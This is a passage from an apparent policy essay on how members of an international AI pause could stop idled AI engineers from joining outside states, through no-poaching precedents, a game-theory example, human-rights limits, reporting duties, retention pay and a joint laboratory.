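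The companies enforced the pacts by keeping lists of firms their recruiters could not call and by complaining to one another. In 2007 Apple's Steve Jobs complained to Eric Schmidt of Google that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer, and Google fired the recruiter. The pacts were fairly easy to enforce because there were only a few companies and each soon heard about a forbidden call. Members of a pause would have some of the same advantages if engineers reported the offers they received.

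This arrangement lowered engineers' pay. The economist Matthew Gibson compared pay at these companies with pay elsewhere, before and after the Justice Department's investigation, and estimated that the pacts had reduced salaries by 5.6 per cent and also lowered stock bonuses. An AI engineer with a package of $1.5 million a year would lose about $84,000 if the same percentage applied.

About 64,000 employees brought a class action. Their expert put the damage at roughly $3 billion, or $48,000 each. The companies, including Lucasfilm, paid $435 million to settle, about $6,800 each before legal fees. The Justice Department's case ended with a ban on such agreements but no fine. A treaty between governments would probably not break antitrust law in the same way, but it could still reduce engineers' pay.

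Facebook never joined the no-poaching pacts. Google's managers wanted an agreement with Facebook in 2008, after it had begun hiring many of their staff, but Sheryl Sandberg later testified that she had refused to limit Facebook's recruiting. In late 2010 Google raised everyone's salary by at least 10 per cent, partly to stop losing people to rivals such as Facebook. The Justice Department had just ended the pacts, so renewed competition among their former members may explain some of the increase. Even so, one growing company outside the pacts could offer Google's engineers the alternative that the pacts were meant to deny them.

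### One bidder outside the agreement

To see why an outside bidder matters so much, suppose two members of a pause each have 20 idled engineers who are willing to move abroad. Each engineer is worth 2 points to the country where they work, and a member loses 10 points by running a recruitment drive.

An outside bidder, if there is one, hires all the willing engineers in a country that the other member leaves alone, and half of them if the other member recruits there too. Each engineer it hires also costs both members 1 point, because the rival project becomes more dangerous. The table shows how each member does compared with everyone staying at home:

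| What the two members do | No outside bidder | One outside bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a promise not to recruit | 0 each | −80 each |
| One recruits and the other does not | +30 for the recruiter, −40 for the other | −60 for the recruiter, −70 for the other |
| Both recruit | −10 each | −50 each |

Without an outside bidder, each member does better by recruiting, whether or not the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had recruited. A commitment not to recruit could help them if each could check that the other was keeping it. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the same is true of a wider AI agreement, since restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also bound.

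Even if the members trust each other to keep a promise not to recruit, keeping it leaves both worse off when an outsider is also bidding. All 40 engineers go to the outsider if both members keep the promise, compared with only 20 if both break it. A member that recruits even helps one that does not, by keeping ten engineers away from the outsider. The members would therefore be wrong to commit not to hire one another's engineers while a well-equipped outsider was still bidding.

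The result depends on how attractive the outsider is to engineers. If it had few chips and hardly anyone wanted to work there, the members' choices would look more like those in the first column. Chip controls could therefore make a non-recruitment commitment more useful, though they would also make it less necessary.

### Leaving, working and being watched

An agreement that stopped engineers from emigrating would conflict with the right to leave one's country. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects that right but lets governments restrict it by law when national security requires it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in 1999 that a government could not stop someone from leaving merely because they held state secrets. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for refusing a passport to a man who had worked for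 a state rocket designer.

An idled engineer seems to have an even stronger case, since tacit knowledge of how to train a model is usually not a state secret. A government that feared superintelligence could reply that the danger is much greater than the loss of a rocket design, but it would still have to show why it needed to stop this particular person and why a ban on the work was not enough. These arguments would carry less weight in some of the countries that matter most, because China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia have not joined.

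A non-recruitment commitment interferes less with the right to leave because it restricts hiring by governments rather than the movement of engineers. In practice, however, an engineer who is free to leave might find work only in a state outside the treaty. The commitment would then push the most determined engineers towards the states that members least want them to join.

A non-recruitment commitment also raises a problem with the right to work, because it singles people out for work that was lawful when they did it. A ban on restricted research, by contrast, applies to everyone and leaves other AI work open, much as a ban on chemical weapons leaves chemists free to make medicines. If members adopted a non-recruitment commitment anyway, they could make it fairer by limiting it to a couple of years, paying the engineers during that time and letting them apply for foreign jobs on their own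 initiative. Members would also need to exempt asylum seekers and people moving to join their families.

Monitoring could do more harm than the hiring rules. Scher warns that governments could use some verification measures for political repression or excessive surveillance. A list of several thousand engineers, with their employers and whereabouts, would help inspectors find a secret project, but a government could also use it to find critics or keep them from leaving. Letting the home state supervise interviews might protect engineers from foreign misconduct, or it might frighten them into silence. Requiring employers to report hires would be less intrusive, because the authorities would learn about new jobs but not every journey.

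### Companies and remote work

A rule that bound only governments would have missed the best-known recent moves to China, because a company, Tencent, hired Yao Shunyu and Yonglong Tian. A state could also ask a private company to make an offer and reimburse it through a subsidy or a contract. To prevent this, a non-recruitment commitment would have to cover companies, which would interfere with ordinary hiring. Tencent could no longer recruit from OpenAI, and Google DeepMind could not bring an idled engineer from California to London for permitted work.

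A reporting duty would work better here. Governments already collect employment information for tax and visas, and a company could add a line for experience on large training runs. Both public and private employers would have to report, so inspectors could concentrate on what the person was doing without having to decide whether the state was behind the job offer.

Remote work is harder to detect, because an engineer who advises a foreign team from Seattle needs no visa. Investigators could look for payments from abroad or use of foreign chips, but a few hours of advice on a video call might involve neither. That advice might still save an inexperienced team weeks, for instance by explaining why a training run had failed. But an adviser who heard only a summary of the problem would probably be much less useful than a colleague who was there all day.

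### Paying engineers to stay

Members could compete with foreign offers instead of trying to forbid them. Scher and colleagues cite the American recruitment of German rocket engineers as a precedent for "simply paying them well to act in the interest of the state". They also mention a 1992 US law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. A similar law would help foreign engineers who lost their jobs during a pause and would otherwise have to leave the country.

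The example with two members shows why they should share the cost. A government acting alone would pay up to 3 points to keep an engineer from joining the outsider, 2 for the engineer's work and 1 for the danger avoided. The other member would also gain 1 point from avoiding the danger, so together they should be willing to pay 4. With ten members facing the same danger, the total would be 12. A government that considered only its own interests would therefore spend too little, especially on engineers who lived in a poorer member state.

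A fund that supported 1,000 engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* proposes funding the treaty body on a scale based on UN contributions. If the fund used the UN's current scale, the United States would pay about $220 million a year and China about $200 million. The fund should not require applicants to show a foreign offer, because that would give engineers a good reason to seek one.

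Money alone would not satisfy people who wanted difficult work, so the members could also set up a joint laboratory. European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 partly to stop physicists from leaving for the United States. A joint AI laboratory could work on safety and on ways for inspectors to detect secret training. This work, along with the supervised training runs that MIRI's draft allows, could let engineers keep using many of their skills with good colleagues, which they might value more than another $200,000.

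The laboratory would also make it harder for a state to keep a secret reserve of engineers, because everyone's staff would work together. But it might help American and Chinese engineers exchange unpublished training methods, and the host country would have an experienced team on its territory if the pause collapsed. Dividing the laboratory among several countries would reduce the host's advantage. Members could limit the exchange of methods by giving sensitive ones only to the people who needed them, though this would make some of the work duller.

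Counter-offers have a mixed record and would have little effect on engineers who opposed the pause and wanted to train frontier models. Treaty members would need chip controls to limit what those engineers could achieve abroad.

The strongest combination would be a ban on the work, strict chip controls, jointly funded jobs and a duty to report hires. In the earlier example of a senior engineer in San Francisco, either higher pay at home or a chip shortage could leave the foreign offer too low, but by only $100,000 a year, so if the figures are slightly wrong, the engineer might still accept. Together, the two measures would leave the offer $600,000 short.

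A broad non-recruitment commitment would add little to this combination and could easily make things worse. A narrower one might be useful if every state with large amounts of compute joined. The United States and China could then promise not to recruit each other's former training staff, with exceptions for the joint laboratory. Each would have good reason to watch the other, and both would be willing to hear from engineers who had turned down offers.
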